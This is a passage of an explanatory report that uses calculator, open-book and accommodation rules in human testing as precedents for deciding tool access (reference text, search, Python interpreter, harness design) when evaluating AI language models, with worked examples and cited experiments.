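# Calculator, Open-Book and Accommodation Rules in Human Testing as Precedents for Tool Access in AI Evaluation

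## Target skills, access skills and tool conditions

A testing condition is any rule about how candidates take a test and what they may use during it. Some mathematics papers allow calculators and others forbid them; in the United States, the SAT college-admission test and the Advanced Placement (AP) examinations each have a calculator policy. Some professional examinations let candidates consult a reference book. Candidates with disabilities may get extra time, large print or a person who reads the questions to them. Each of these rules rests on a judgment about whether the test still measures the same thing with the aid as without it.

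People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to make a similar judgment. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can take a test with only the question. An evaluator can also give it documents, a search engine or a computer to run programs on, and each of these may change its score. Researchers in educational measurement have worked for decades on whether scores obtained under different conditions are scores on the same test, so their vocabulary is the place to start.

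### Constructs and validity

Much of that vocabulary comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American bodies have published the *Standards* together since 1966: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition is free to read in their *Open Access Files*.

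A construct is the knowledge, ability or other characteristic that a test's makers intend it to measure, such as mathematics achievement or depression. Examiners cannot observe a construct directly. They infer it from answers, so they need evidence that the inference is valid.

The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, and they reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A mathematics score might be used both to place a pupil in an advanced course and to judge the pupil's teacher, and each use needs its own evidence. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) gives the general reason: scores depend on the people answering and the context of the assessment as well as on the items (the individual questions or tasks). The same items may therefore yield scores with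 a different meaning under new conditions.

Messick names two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a reading test uses only one type of passage. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something the test should not measure. Messick holds that both occur in every assessment, so an examiner can only ask how much of each there is.

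Irrelevant variance can make test scores too low or too high. A test of subject knowledge written in needlessly dense prose gives poor readers scores that are too low, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. His examples of the opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, are a reading passage that some candidates already know well and a sight-reading piece that some musicians have already practised. The same problem arises in AI evaluation when a model has seen the test questions during training, which evaluators call contamination.

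Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". The answer depends on what the score is claimed to show, and can differ even for identical items. Dense prose in the knowledge test distorts the score if it is meant to measure how much a candidate knows, but belongs in the test if the score is meant to predict performance in a job that needs both the knowledge and a lot of reading. Messick similarly treats skill in communicating mathematical ideas as noise in a test of mathematical knowledge, but as part of the construct in a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted.

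### The same aid on two tests

A target skill is one that the examiners mean to measure. An access skill is one that a candidate needs to take the test but that the examiners do not mean to measure. Lovett bases his account of changed test conditions on this distinction in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, a 2023 teaching module for people who work with tests. He argues that an aid should make up for a missing access skill but never for a missing target skill.

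An arithmetic test for ten-year-olds might ask how many rolls a baker made if she packed 18 into each of 7 boxes and had 5 left over. The target skills are recognizing that the problem requires multiplication and then addition, and calculating the answer, 131. The child also has to read the question, and one who is good at arithmetic but reads slowly may get it wrong for that reason. If an adult reads the question aloud, the child still has to choose the operations and calculate, but the score is better evidence of arithmetic skill because it depends less on reading.

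On a reading test, an adult who reads the passage aloud may be doing the student's task. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, Sireci (2008) reviewed this case for the board that governs the American national assessment. He describes a worry that reading aloud turns a test of reading comprehension into one of oral comprehension. He concludes that extra time may be appropriate on reading tests, but that reading aloud probably changes what the test measures.

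The statistical evidence for that conclusion is thin. Sireci cites an unpublished 1997 study in which Tippets and Michaels used factor analysis, which infers from the pattern of item scores how many underlying abilities a test draws on. The same two-factor pattern fitted both the ordinary and the read-aloud administrations, and they took this as support for the construct being unchanged. But a listening test might well show the same internal pattern as the reading test it replaced, so the match is weak evidence about which ability produced the answers. The stronger argument comes from the definition of the construct. Someone reading aloud does the decoding, the skill of turning print into words, for the candidate. This matters if the test is supposed to measure decoding, but it would be harmless there too if the test were supposed to measure understanding of language by any route.

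Memory, too, can be either a target skill or an access skill. Lovett's list of access skills for an exam in a psychometrics class includes recalling learned information under time pressure, along with seeing the page and filling in the answer sheet. The target skill in that class is explaining and applying the theory of test scores. An anatomy examiner, however, might reasonably treat recall as the target. Much of the disagreement over open-book testing, for people and for models, is about whether recall is a target skill or an access skill.

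### Accommodation and modification

An accommodation changes testing conditions to remove a barrier without changing the construct being tested, while a modification changes the construct. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) quotes in full the definition in the *Standards*, under which scores from accommodated tests should be comparable enough with ordinary scores for examiners to pool the two. Examiners do not have the same licence to pool scores from a modified test.

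Sorting changes by whether they alter a test's content, as was once common, is an unreliable way to tell whether they alter the construct. Reading a passage aloud changes no words but may replace the construct, while rewording the baker question in simpler English changes the content but still tests the same arithmetic. Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, therefore propose replacing the two categories with a continuum from appropriate to inappropriate changes. They would place each change by asking which access skills a candidate lacks, which adaptations are available, and what the target construct is.

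Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but says that in practice people often do not know whether scores stay comparable. He therefore uses "accommodation" for both kinds of change and judges comparability from the evidence in each case. His caution is fair, because people can easily mistake calling a change an accommodation for showing that it is one. Still, the two words are useful for stating what the evidence would have to show.

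### Phillips's questions

In 1994 S. E. Phillips, writing on high-stakes tests, set out five questions for examiners to ask before they depart from standard conditions. Lovett gives them in updated wording and applies them to a candidate who asks for extra time on a certification test for a health-care profession. In paraphrase:

1. Will the change affect the statistical properties of the test, such as its reliability or how well it predicts outside results? For the health-care candidate, examiners would look at research that compares scores under standard and extended time.
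2. Will it compromise measurement of the target skills? Here they would ask content experts and the users of the scores whether working fast is part of the job.
3. Would it also raise the scores of candidates without a disability?
4. Could the candidate adapt to the standard conditions? The candidate's records should show a need for extra time, as opposed to a preference for it.
5. Is the process of deciding itself reliable and valid? This concerns the standard of proof for a disability and the way reviewers apply it.

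Phillips and Lovett disagree about what follows when the answer to the third question is yes. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that for Phillips, a yes suggested the change might not be defensible. Lovett would have the examiner return to the second question, or consider giving the aid to everyone as part of the test's design. Lovett's approach seems better. Small, cramped print slows most candidates down, and larger print might help them all without affecting the knowledge being tested. A bad aid can also pass the third question. On a decoding test, having someone read the text aloud may help poor readers a great deal and fluent readers little. Examiners hope to see this pattern, which later researchers call a differential boost, from a good accommodation, but here the aid supplies the target skill. Dembitzer and Kettler make a related complaint that much of the research has assumed a change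 must pass this comparison to be considered appropriate. They suggest that other validity evidence may be a better first step, because so much depends on a clear definition of the construct.

The fifth question appears to be more than administrative, because accommodation rates vary widely. According to Rodriguez and Thurlow, the share of students with disabilities who receive accommodations in American state assessments ranges from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on the state, grade and subject. They add that they cannot tell from the data whether rates vary as much among students in the same disability category. Lovett reproduces figures from a 2019 *New York Times* report in which 5.8% of students in the top 1% of schools by income had an accommodation plan under American disability law, compared with 1.5% in the bottom 1%. Need may differ between schools, but it is unlikely to explain the whole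 gap.

Sireci adds that an aid may measure a student more accurately and still give that student an unfair advantage over others who did not receive it, a point the five questions leave implicit. An examiner who thinks only about the individual candidate will see the gain in accuracy but overlook the unfairness to others.

### Four tool conditions for AI systems

AI systems can be tested under roughly four conditions, which differ in the materials the system may use. One question can illustrate all four: how many days' notice must a landlord give a particular tenant under a particular housing statute?

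In the closed-book condition, the model answers using only the question and its trained weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed during the test. Anything the model retains of the statute is stored in those weights. A correct answer suggests that the model learned the rule in training, or learned enough to work it out, but it may also mean that the training data included this very question.

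In the supplied-text condition, the evaluator gives the model the question and selected reference material, here the statute itself. Recall of the rule matters far less, but the model still has to read the text, find the clause that fits this tenant and apply it. It does not have to know which text to look for, because the evaluator chose the document.

In the search condition, the model finds material itself, either in a fixed collection or on the open web. It has to phrase a query, tell a current statute from a repealed one, and decide when it has read enough. The choice of source matters for validity because another evaluator can repeat a test on a fixed collection exactly, while the open web changes from week to week and may contain the test questions with their answers.

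Under full tool access the model may search, run code and use other software. It could fetch the statute, read the tenancy dates from a spreadsheet and write a short program to count the days. For the baker's rolls, it could do the multiplication with a line of code. The score then depends on whether the model picks suitable tools, uses them correctly and notices when one returns an error.

Each of these tool conditions removes one demand on the model and adds another, so a condition with more tools does not always make the test easier. With web search, the model no longer has to rely on recall, but it has to judge sources. A model with a good memory and poor judgment could conceivably do worse with the web than without it. In the terms of educational testing, the need to judge sources adds irrelevant variance if the claim is about legal knowledge, but it is part of the construct if the claim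 is about doing a paralegal's work.

### The harness and the meaning of "the model"

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to open a web page or run a program. The harness gives the model its task. When the model writes a request for a search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The harness also manages the model's context, which is the text available to it at a given moment, and may have to cut or condense earlier material when the context grows too long.

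Even a closed-book test needs a small harness to present the question and extract the answer from the reply. Whoever builds the harness decides how many steps the model gets, what it sees of its earlier work, and whether a badly formatted request ends the attempt or can be retried. These decisions can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same.

"The model" can mean the weights alone or the whole system of weights, harness and tools. If a claim concerns the weights, the harness is a testing condition, like the lighting in an examination hall, and a clumsy one adds construct-irrelevant difficulty. If the claim concerns a product a company is about to deploy, the harness is part of the candidate, and replacing it with a better one means testing a different candidate. When a score is published without a description of its harness, readers cannot tell which of these claims it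 supports.

### What benchmark authors report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research articles on benchmarks for large language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The review began with 46,114 articles from six main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what ability its authors said they were measuring, what tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed from the results.

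Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area. Only 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and that count is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About a third (32.4%) compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

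These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. More importantly for this subject, the published list of review questions covers response formats and worked examples in the prompt, but not tools. The review therefore shows how often authors argue for validity in general, but not how often they justify a closed-book test or a test with search.

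Its advice, however, follows the logic of target and access skills quite closely. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure only the intended ability. They note that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model, and they suggest testing the format skill separately and allowing retries. If a benchmark requires world knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, they suggest testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores.

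Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, as their worked example. Its creators described the difficulty as a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, saw arithmetic as a possible confounder, and gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues approve of the motive but object that the calculator was not part of the benchmark, so another team could run the same problems without one and report a score under the same name. They would prefer to build the calculator into the benchmark, or to let the model answer with an expression such as 18 × 7 + 5 and have the scoring software evaluate it.

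A human test's rules can shape its items, and the effects remain when the items are reused in AI evaluation. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. They argue that results on these problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, which they say language models struggle with. A model with access to code might handle both equally well, so the same problems could underrepresent arithmetic for models without code but be adequate for models with it.

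GSM8K tests whether a model can set up a problem and, if no calculator is allowed, whether it can also compute the answer. Either version could be worth running, but a reader who sees only "GSM8K" and a percentage cannot tell which abilities were tested. The same uncertainty arises with an open statute book, a person reading the questions aloud, a search engine, or a harness that allows a second try, any of which might change the ability being measured.

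## Calculators in examinations and code execution for models

Designing GSM8K required deciding whether arithmetic was part of solving a word problem. Examination boards make the same kind of decision when they write calculator rules, and since at least 1991 researchers have run experiments on how such rules affect scores. For a language model, the counterpart of a calculator is code execution, in which the harness runs programs that the model writes.

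### From the steps of an item to a rule

An examiner can apply Lovett's distinction between target and access skills to calculators by listing the steps an item requires, marking those that are target skills, and permitting only the calculator functions that perform the other steps.

Suppose a candidate must find the exact length of the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 12 cm and an area of 7 cm². Working by hand, the candidate might call the sides x and y and write x + y = 6 and xy = 7. Replacing y with 6 − x gives x(6 − x) = 7, so x² − 6x + 7 = 0. Adding 2 to both sides gives (x − 3)² = 2, so x is either 3 + √2 or 3 − √2. The longer side is 3 + √2 cm, or about 4.414 cm.

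Four-function calculators add, subtract, multiply and divide, and many also take square roots. They are almost no use here. They can halve the perimeter and calculate √2 as about 1.414, but the candidate still has to do all the algebra.

With a graphing calculator, a candidate can plot y = 6 − x and y = 7/x and read off where the graphs cross, at x ≈ 1.586 and x ≈ 4.414. The candidate has to set up the problem but does hardly any algebra. The calculator gives decimals instead of the exact form, but this hardly matters if the item is multiple choice. A candidate facing the options 3 + √2, 2 + √3 and 1 + √7 can convert them to 4.414, 3.732 and 3.646 and pick the match.

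A calculator with a computer algebra system (CAS) manipulates symbols as well as numbers. The candidate types in the two equations and gets the solution, 3 + √2 and 3 − √2.

| Step | Four-function | Graphing | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write x + y = 6 and xy = 7 | candidate | candidate | candidate |
| Reduce them to one equation in x | candidate | unnecessary | calculator |
| Solve it | candidate | calculator, as a decimal | calculator, exactly |
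| Give the answer in exact form | candidate | candidate, unless the options give it away | calculator |
| Pick the longer side | candidate | candidate | candidate |

If the target skill is turning a description into equations, all three calculators are acceptable, because the candidate does that step whichever one is used. If the target skill is solving quadratic equations, the CAS calculator does the solving and the graphing calculator does much of it.

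Examiners can also allow calculators but change the question. They might ask for which value of c the equation x² − 6x + c = 0 has exactly one solution. The answer is 9, but a candidate with a CAS calculator still has to know what having one solution implies about the equation before typing anything useful. A graphing calculator helps somewhat more, since the candidate can try values of c until the curve just touches the x-axis.

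### The SAT and AP rules

The College Board, the American organization that runs the SAT and the AP examinations, sets different calculator rules for the two programmes. Its *SAT Calculator Policy* allows candidates to use a calculator on every question of the Math section, but not in the Reading and Writing section. They can bring their own or use the Desmos calculator built into the testing software, which has a scientific and a graphing mode.

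The College Board bars CAS calculators from the SAT. Besides looking for "CAS" in the model's name, it suggests checking whether the calculator can factor and expand algebraic expressions, and whether it can solve equations and give exact symbolic answers as well as decimals. The second of these checks distinguishes the last two columns of the table above. Candidates must also delete any program that does algebra from an otherwise acceptable calculator, because such a program would let a graphing calculator do the same work as a CAS device.

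The College Board's stated reason is that CAS functions can interfere with accurate assessment of the mathematical abilities the SAT is designed to test. This is a construct validity argument in Messick's sense, since a candidate who factors with the calculator earns a score that overstates their own factoring skill. The College Board cites no experiment in the policy and argues instead from what the items demand. That is a reasonable basis, but it leaves open how many SAT items a CAS calculator would make easier than a graphing calculator already does.

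Several of the other SAT prohibitions are security rules and have nothing to do with the construct. The College Board bars calculators with cameras, wireless connections or typewriter-style keyboards, and has candidates tape over infrared ports, to stop them from copying the questions or getting answers from someone else. An evaluator who gives a model a computer has to think about both security and the construct. It helps to consider them separately, because a security rule can be necessary even when the function it blocks would not affect the construct.

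The College Board describes its current guidelines as "a clarification of existing policy", explaining that CAS technology had become more widely available and that its old description of prohibited features no longer captured what it meant. But it also confirms that some calculators it used to permit are no longer allowed. Texas Instruments announced in May 2025 that the policy "was changed" to exclude CAS functions from the August weekend SAT onward, and warned that some of its packaging still described CAS models as allowed. This was a change for students who owned those models. Anyone comparing SAT scores from before and after August 2025 should also treat it as a change, because some earlier candidates may have had a function that later candidates did not.

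The rules for AP examinations, which test college-level courses taken in high school, vary by subject. The College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy* approves some graphing calculators that the SAT policy prohibits, such as the TI-89, the TI-Nspire CAS and the HP Prime. The College Board's only explanation in its SAT policy is that CAS functions do not present the same problem for AP exams, but the structure of the AP exams suggests a reason. AP Physics, which allows graphing calculators throughout, tests physics, and rearranging an equation is closer to an access skill. AP Calculus does test symbolic skill, but candidates take parts of it without a calculator, so CAS cannot help them there.

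Other AP rules fit the same reading fairly well. Economics candidates may use only a four-function calculator, which is enough for the arithmetic in an economics problem. Statistics candidates are expected to have a graphing calculator with statistical functions, presumably because the course is more about choosing and interpreting procedures than carrying them out by hand. The two computer science exams allow no calculator except as an accommodation.

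SAT candidates must remove stored documents from their calculators, while AP candidates need not clear the memory and may use a calculator with built-in constants and formulas from physics, chemistry or mathematics. An AP Physics student with extensive notes stored on the calculator is therefore taking something close to an open-book exam. From 2027, the College Board will no longer allow handheld calculators with storage, such as graphing calculators, in AP Biology and AP Environmental Science.

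### Examinations in two parts

A board that wants to measure both hand calculation and problem solving with a calculator can split the examination. In AP Calculus and AP Precalculus, the multiple-choice and free-response sections each have a part that requires a graphing calculator and a part that forbids one. The main National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, has also allowed calculators on only part of its mathematics test (Brookings, 2016). Brookings notes that the main NAEP largely follows the curriculum views of the country's mathematics teachers' association.

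Splitting an examination into calculator and no-calculator parts works better than a single rule because each part can have items written for its own condition. The no-calculator part can include items that a calculator would defeat, such as judging without calculating whether 0.499 × 612 is more or less than 306. The calculator part can use awkward numbers and functions that have no neat solution. However, each part has fewer items, and a single total mixes two abilities unless the board reports them separately.

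In *Audio, Calculators, and Word Processors*, the College Board explains that a student with an approved accommodation may use a four-function calculator in the no-calculator parts of AP Calculus. Such a calculator does arithmetic but cannot differentiate or integrate. The College Board is treating arithmetic as an access skill for that student and calculus as the construct being tested. A CAS calculator would change what the exam tests, because it can do the calculus itself.

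### Evidence from calculator experiments

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization that develops many large-scale tests. The studies generally find that calculators affect total scores less than one might expect, and that the effects vary from item to item.

In the largest of these experiments, *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*, Morgan and Stevens (1991) gave experimental versions of the AP Calculus examinations to nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. They wrote the 40 items of Section I to be solvable without a calculator and let about half the students use one. Section II items required a calculator, and everyone had one. Calculators substantially improved performance on only 3 of the Section I items, although students with calculators got higher total scores.

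In the same study, Section I scores were less reliable for the students with calculators, meaning that students' performance was less consistent from item to item. This was possibly because the scores also reflected differences in skill with the device, not just in calculus. Morgan and Stevens also found that students whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives did better on both sections than students with scientific calculators. That comparison is harder to interpret because it relies on students' reports of which calculators they used, and students in better-equipped schools or stronger classes may have been more likely to own the advanced models.

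In *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, 1995), college-bound juniors (in their second-to-last year) from 275 high schools took a test of 70 SAT mathematics questions, and a random half of them could use calculators. Random assignment makes this comparison cleaner than one between students who own different devices. Men and women benefited about equally, as did White, African American and Asian American students, while Latino students benefited slightly more. Time pressure was about the same with and without calculators.

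The effects on individual questions ranged from positive through neutral to negative. Difficulty was a poor guide to which questions a calculator would affect, since both easy and hard questions could show an effect or none. A calculator could also make a question a better or worse measure of mathematical reasoning. If a question requires a clever setup followed by tedious division, a calculator does the division and lets the question test the setup more directly, but a question about estimating then mainly tests whether the candidate can key in the numbers. A calculator could also plausibly hurt performance when a candidate spends time keying in something that could have been quickly simplified. The College Board still advises SAT candidates that they are better off without the calculator on some questions.

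Bridgeman also found that students who routinely used calculators on classroom tests had a relative advantage on the calculator version. Allowing a tool therefore introduces a new access skill, which is knowing how to use the tool. The College Board sensibly advises students to practise with the calculator they will use on test day, but a student whose school never taught with calculators benefits less from being allowed one than a student whose school did.

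Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, found that some SAT items were no longer appropriate once candidates could have a calculator, because the items then measured quite different skills. These items are the clearest cases for removal. They also studied the anchor test, a set of shared items that testing organizations use to put two versions of an exam on one scale. Calculators make some items easier, so if only one group has a calculator for the anchor, that group looks more able than it is. Dorans and Lawrence concluded that both groups must take the anchor under the same condition, and they described a special study for making the adjustment.

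A similar question arose when the designers of the GRE, a test for admission to American graduate schools, planned to add a calculator. They had already tried out many questions without one and needed to know whether the difficulty figures from those trials were still usable. Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008), in *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, concluded that for questions likely to show a calculator effect, it would be enough to add about four points to the percentage of correct answers, so 60% would become about 64%. Most questions needed no adjustment, and the researchers expected little or no effect on differences between men and women or between ethnic groups. Their 2014 chapter describes the study as covering ordinary multiple-choice questions and quantitative comparisons, in which candidates decide which of two quantities is larger.

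Classroom research on calculators is sometimes cited in the same debates, but it answers a different question. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled the results of 53 studies in a meta-analysis of achievement and attitudes. Pupils who use calculators in lessons for weeks or months may learn different things, so a difference in their later scores can reflect what they learned as well as the calculator's help during the test. An examiner choosing a rule for test day needs experiments such as Bridgeman's, in which the teaching had already happened and only the testing condition changed.

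The experiments support sorting test items by how a calculator affects them before choosing a calculator rule. A calculator makes no difference to many items, removes incidental work from some, and does the work that a few were meant to test. The average effect over the whole test can be small even when those few items no longer test the intended skill. Most of this evidence predates the SAT's built-in graphing calculator, and none of it measures how much a CAS calculator would raise SAT scores.

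### An interpreter as a calculator

When evaluators let a model execute code, they usually give it an interpreter for Python, a general-purpose programming language. A Python interpreter is hard to place in the table of devices above. It does arithmetic, and with standard add-on libraries it can do the numerical work of a graphing calculator. With SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, it is also a computer algebra system. A model with SymPy could solve the rectangle problem exactly in a line or two of code, so SAT rules would prohibit its interpreter.

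*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tests what such an interpreter adds on engineering problems. It uses 150 templates in chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes out a problem, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. A single reactor-sizing template can produce any number of different problems. Three experts in each branch certified the templates, and the researchers could then check a model's intermediate values as well as its final answer.

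In the main evaluation, eleven models answered without tools or reference material. Gull and colleagues then retested models on 450 of the problems, three from each template, each time changing one condition and comparing a model's new answers with its earlier answers to the same problems. This design can't be used in quite the same form with people, because students remember problems they have already solved, which is why Bridgeman compared random halves of a sample. A model with fixed weights does not remember its first attempt unless someone puts it in the prompt.

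Final answers earned 1 if everything the problem asked for was right, 0.5 if only part of it was, and 0 otherwise, including when the model gave no readable answer. The researchers treated a change as bounded if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely between -0.05 and 0.05. This is stronger evidence that a change is small than the lack of a significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss even a large change.

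The open-book experiment added the governing equations to the question, without any tables of data or constants. This was possible for the 135 templates that state their equations, which gave 405 problems. In the open-tool experiment, two models could call a Python interpreter up to eight times before giving a final answer. The interpreter had SymPy and two numerical libraries. Each program could run for up to 20 seconds, and a filter blocked access to files and the network.

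| Condition and model | Score before | Score after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations supplied: gpt-oss-20b | 0.810 | 0.878 | +0.068 (0.031 to 0.106) |
| Equations supplied: GPT-5.4 mini | 0.853 | 0.837 | −0.016 (−0.047 to 0.016) |
| Equations supplied: Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.980 | 0.989 | +0.009 (−0.002 to 0.021) |
| Python offered: GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 | 0.859 | −0.003 (−0.040 to 0.036) |
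| Python offered: Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.982 | 0.992 | +0.010 (0.000 to 0.023) |

The equations noticeably improved final answers only for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model and the weakest of the three. Only part of this gain came from not having to recall formulas. The model also left fewer answers empty because of its output limit when it had the equations. On the 388 problems it answered in both runs, the gain was 0.044. With the equations, all three models stated more of the expected intermediate quantities, though the other two models' final answers hardly changed.

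Access to the interpreter changed neither model's score by more than the margin. Gull and colleagues could not run this experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the model that had gained most from the equations, because no service offering it at sufficient numerical precision handled its tool calls reliably. The omission was reasonable, since a broken connection to the tool would have added an obstacle unrelated to engineering. The SAT guards against a similar obstacle by letting candidates switch to the built-in calculator if their own fails.

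### Why the interpreter added so little

The two models failed to improve for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.982 without the tool, so it could gain at most 0.018. It gained 0.010, more than half of that, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Testing candidates who already score near the maximum gives little evidence of how much a calculator would help them on harder problems.

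GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.862, which left plenty of room to improve, and most of its mistakes were of a kind that an interpreter would be expected to fix. Domain experts read 39 of its wrong answers from the runs without tools, and the majority judged 29 of them to be calculation errors, meaning that the approach was right but the arithmetic or algebra was wrong. Yet the model called the interpreter on only 18% of the problems, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 5.

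Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason longer before answering helped it much more than offering it a calculator. With its reasoning setting raised to medium, its score without any tool rose from 0.862 to 0.964 on the same 450 problems, so it could avoid most of its original errors without a calculator. The experiment did not test how the model would score if it were required to compute with code. Gull and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a limit on what an offered tool adds.

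The SAT allows calculators, whereas parts of AP Calculus require them. The EngTrace problems are examination-style exercises that a capable solver can do without running code, so they are more like the first section of Morgan and Stevens's experiment than the second. In that section, too, the tool made little difference on most items. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model uses an interpreter needs problems that cannot reasonably be done without one, such as fitting a curve to ten thousand measurements.

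With the interpreter, the share of GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers that contained a faulty displayed calculation did fall, from 12.5% to 9.4%. The model may have calculated more accurately, or it may have moved some of the arithmetic into its programs, which were not checked, leaving fewer displayed calculations to flag. Bridgeman's questions included both gains and losses, and the interpreter could likewise have helped on some EngTrace problems and hurt on others without changing the average.

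### When the interpreter does the target work

On other problems, code can replace the reasoning being tested as well as the arithmetic. Suppose a competition question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 7. A student would subtract the 333 multiples of 3 and the 142 multiples of 7 from 1,000, then add back the 47 multiples of 21 that had been subtracted twice, which gives 572. The question tests whether the student notices the double subtraction. A model with an interpreter can check all 1,000 numbers in two lines of code without needing to notice it.

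Whether that matters depends on the claim, as it did for the rectangle. If an evaluator wants to know whether the system can solve counting problems correctly, the loop is a good method, and many mathematicians would use it to check their work. If the claim is about mathematical reasoning without computational help, the interpreter has supplied the skill being tested. Problems from calculator-free competitions such as AIME are especially vulnerable to this because their small numbers are easy to search exhaustively.

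For this reason, when a model is reported to have scored some percentage "with Python", readers also need to know whether it had to use the interpreter or only could, how often it did, which libraries it had, and how long each program could run. Gull and colleagues give all four, so readers know that the tool was optional, that symbolic algebra was available, and that the time limit was short. A longer limit alone could change the outcome on problems where exhaustive search is slow.

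The simplest way to copy the SAT's finer distinction, which permits arithmetic but withholds algebra, would be the method Bean and colleagues suggested for GSM8K, in which the model writes an expression and the scoring software computes it. This works like a four-function calculator and leaves the choice of operations to the model. The distinction is much harder to enforce when the model has a full interpreter. Removing SymPy takes away the ready-made algebra, but a model that can program can write its own equation solver or try values until one fits. The College Board can require SAT candidates to delete algebra programs before the test, and few could write a new one during it, but a capable model can write one in seconds. An evaluator who wants to measure algebra itself would therefore do better to follow AP Calculus, which prohibits calculators on some items.

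## Open-book rules in school and professional examinations

A reference book takes over part of a candidate's recall, as a calculator takes over part of the calculation. Examiners who allow books therefore have to decide whether memory is a skill the exam is meant to test, much as the College Board has to decide whether algebra is. Books raise a further problem because finding the right fact among thousands of irrelevant ones takes skill and time, whereas a calculator returns the answer to whatever the candidate keys in.

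### What changes when candidates may look things up

Suppose a question for physicians describes a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks which of four antibiotics is most likely to cause dangerous bleeding. Without a reference, the physician has to remember that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect. With a search engine, the physician can find the answer in about a minute by searching the drug names, and someone with no medical training could probably do the same.

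Suppose the question describes a patient with months of tiredness, weight loss and darkening skin, and asks which test to order next. A physician who suspects adrenal failure can look up the right test quickly, but one who doesn't has to search on the symptoms, which fit many illnesses, and may run out of time. With a reference, physicians don't have to remember the name of the test, but they still need medical knowledge to know what to look for.

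Allowing references makes recall count for less and finding and judging material count for more. Scores may also depend on how quickly candidates search, which is construct-irrelevant variance unless the examiners mean to measure search speed.

The time limit in an open-book exam matters as much as the reference allowed. A physician with one minute per question can check a half-remembered fact but cannot learn an unfamiliar subject, while one with ten minutes could look up most of what a typical multiple-choice question requires. Open-book rules also vary in what they allow, from textbooks or the candidate's own notes to free use of the internet (Walland, 2025, *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*).

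### A review of 37 studies

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, a systematic review by Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016). They searched four databases for peer-reviewed articles up to June 2013, found 4,192 and kept 37. At least two researchers read each article and recorded which of six outcomes it covered. Thirty articles covered exam performance, 24 covered the effects of taking the test on learning, 20 covered preparation and 14 covered anxiety. Only five covered psychometrics and logistics, and five covered public perception.

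Candidates appeared to take longer over open-book exams. In studies of performance, students tended to do better on closed-book exams, particularly when they had prepared more for them. The evidence on preparation was mixed, but Durning and colleagues thought that students may study more when they expect a closed-book exam. They found little difference between the formats' effects on learning, but *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2019) later found an advantage for closed-book practice tests. Durning and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify using either format alone, and suggested that licensing bodies combine them.

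If candidates do worse with a book than without one, preparation could explain it. A student who expects to have the book may study less and then spend the exam searching for things that a better-prepared student already knows. *NY Bar Exam Lacking In State Law Portion, Report Finds* (Dong, 2020) describes a possible example, in which a task force found that candidates did not take New York's open-book test of state law seriously. As with classroom calculators, an announced rule can change what candidates learn beforehand as well as what they can do during the exam.

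The review provides less evidence on whether an open-book exam measures the same thing as a closed-book one, because so few of its studies examined the statistical properties of the tests. It also covers very little research from the period when candidates could search the web. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) supplies some of the missing evidence. It compares two groups of second-year medical students at Imperial College London. The 2019 group of 320 students took a closed-book exam. The 2020 group of 337 students took theirs remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic and could use the internet, journals and lecture notes.

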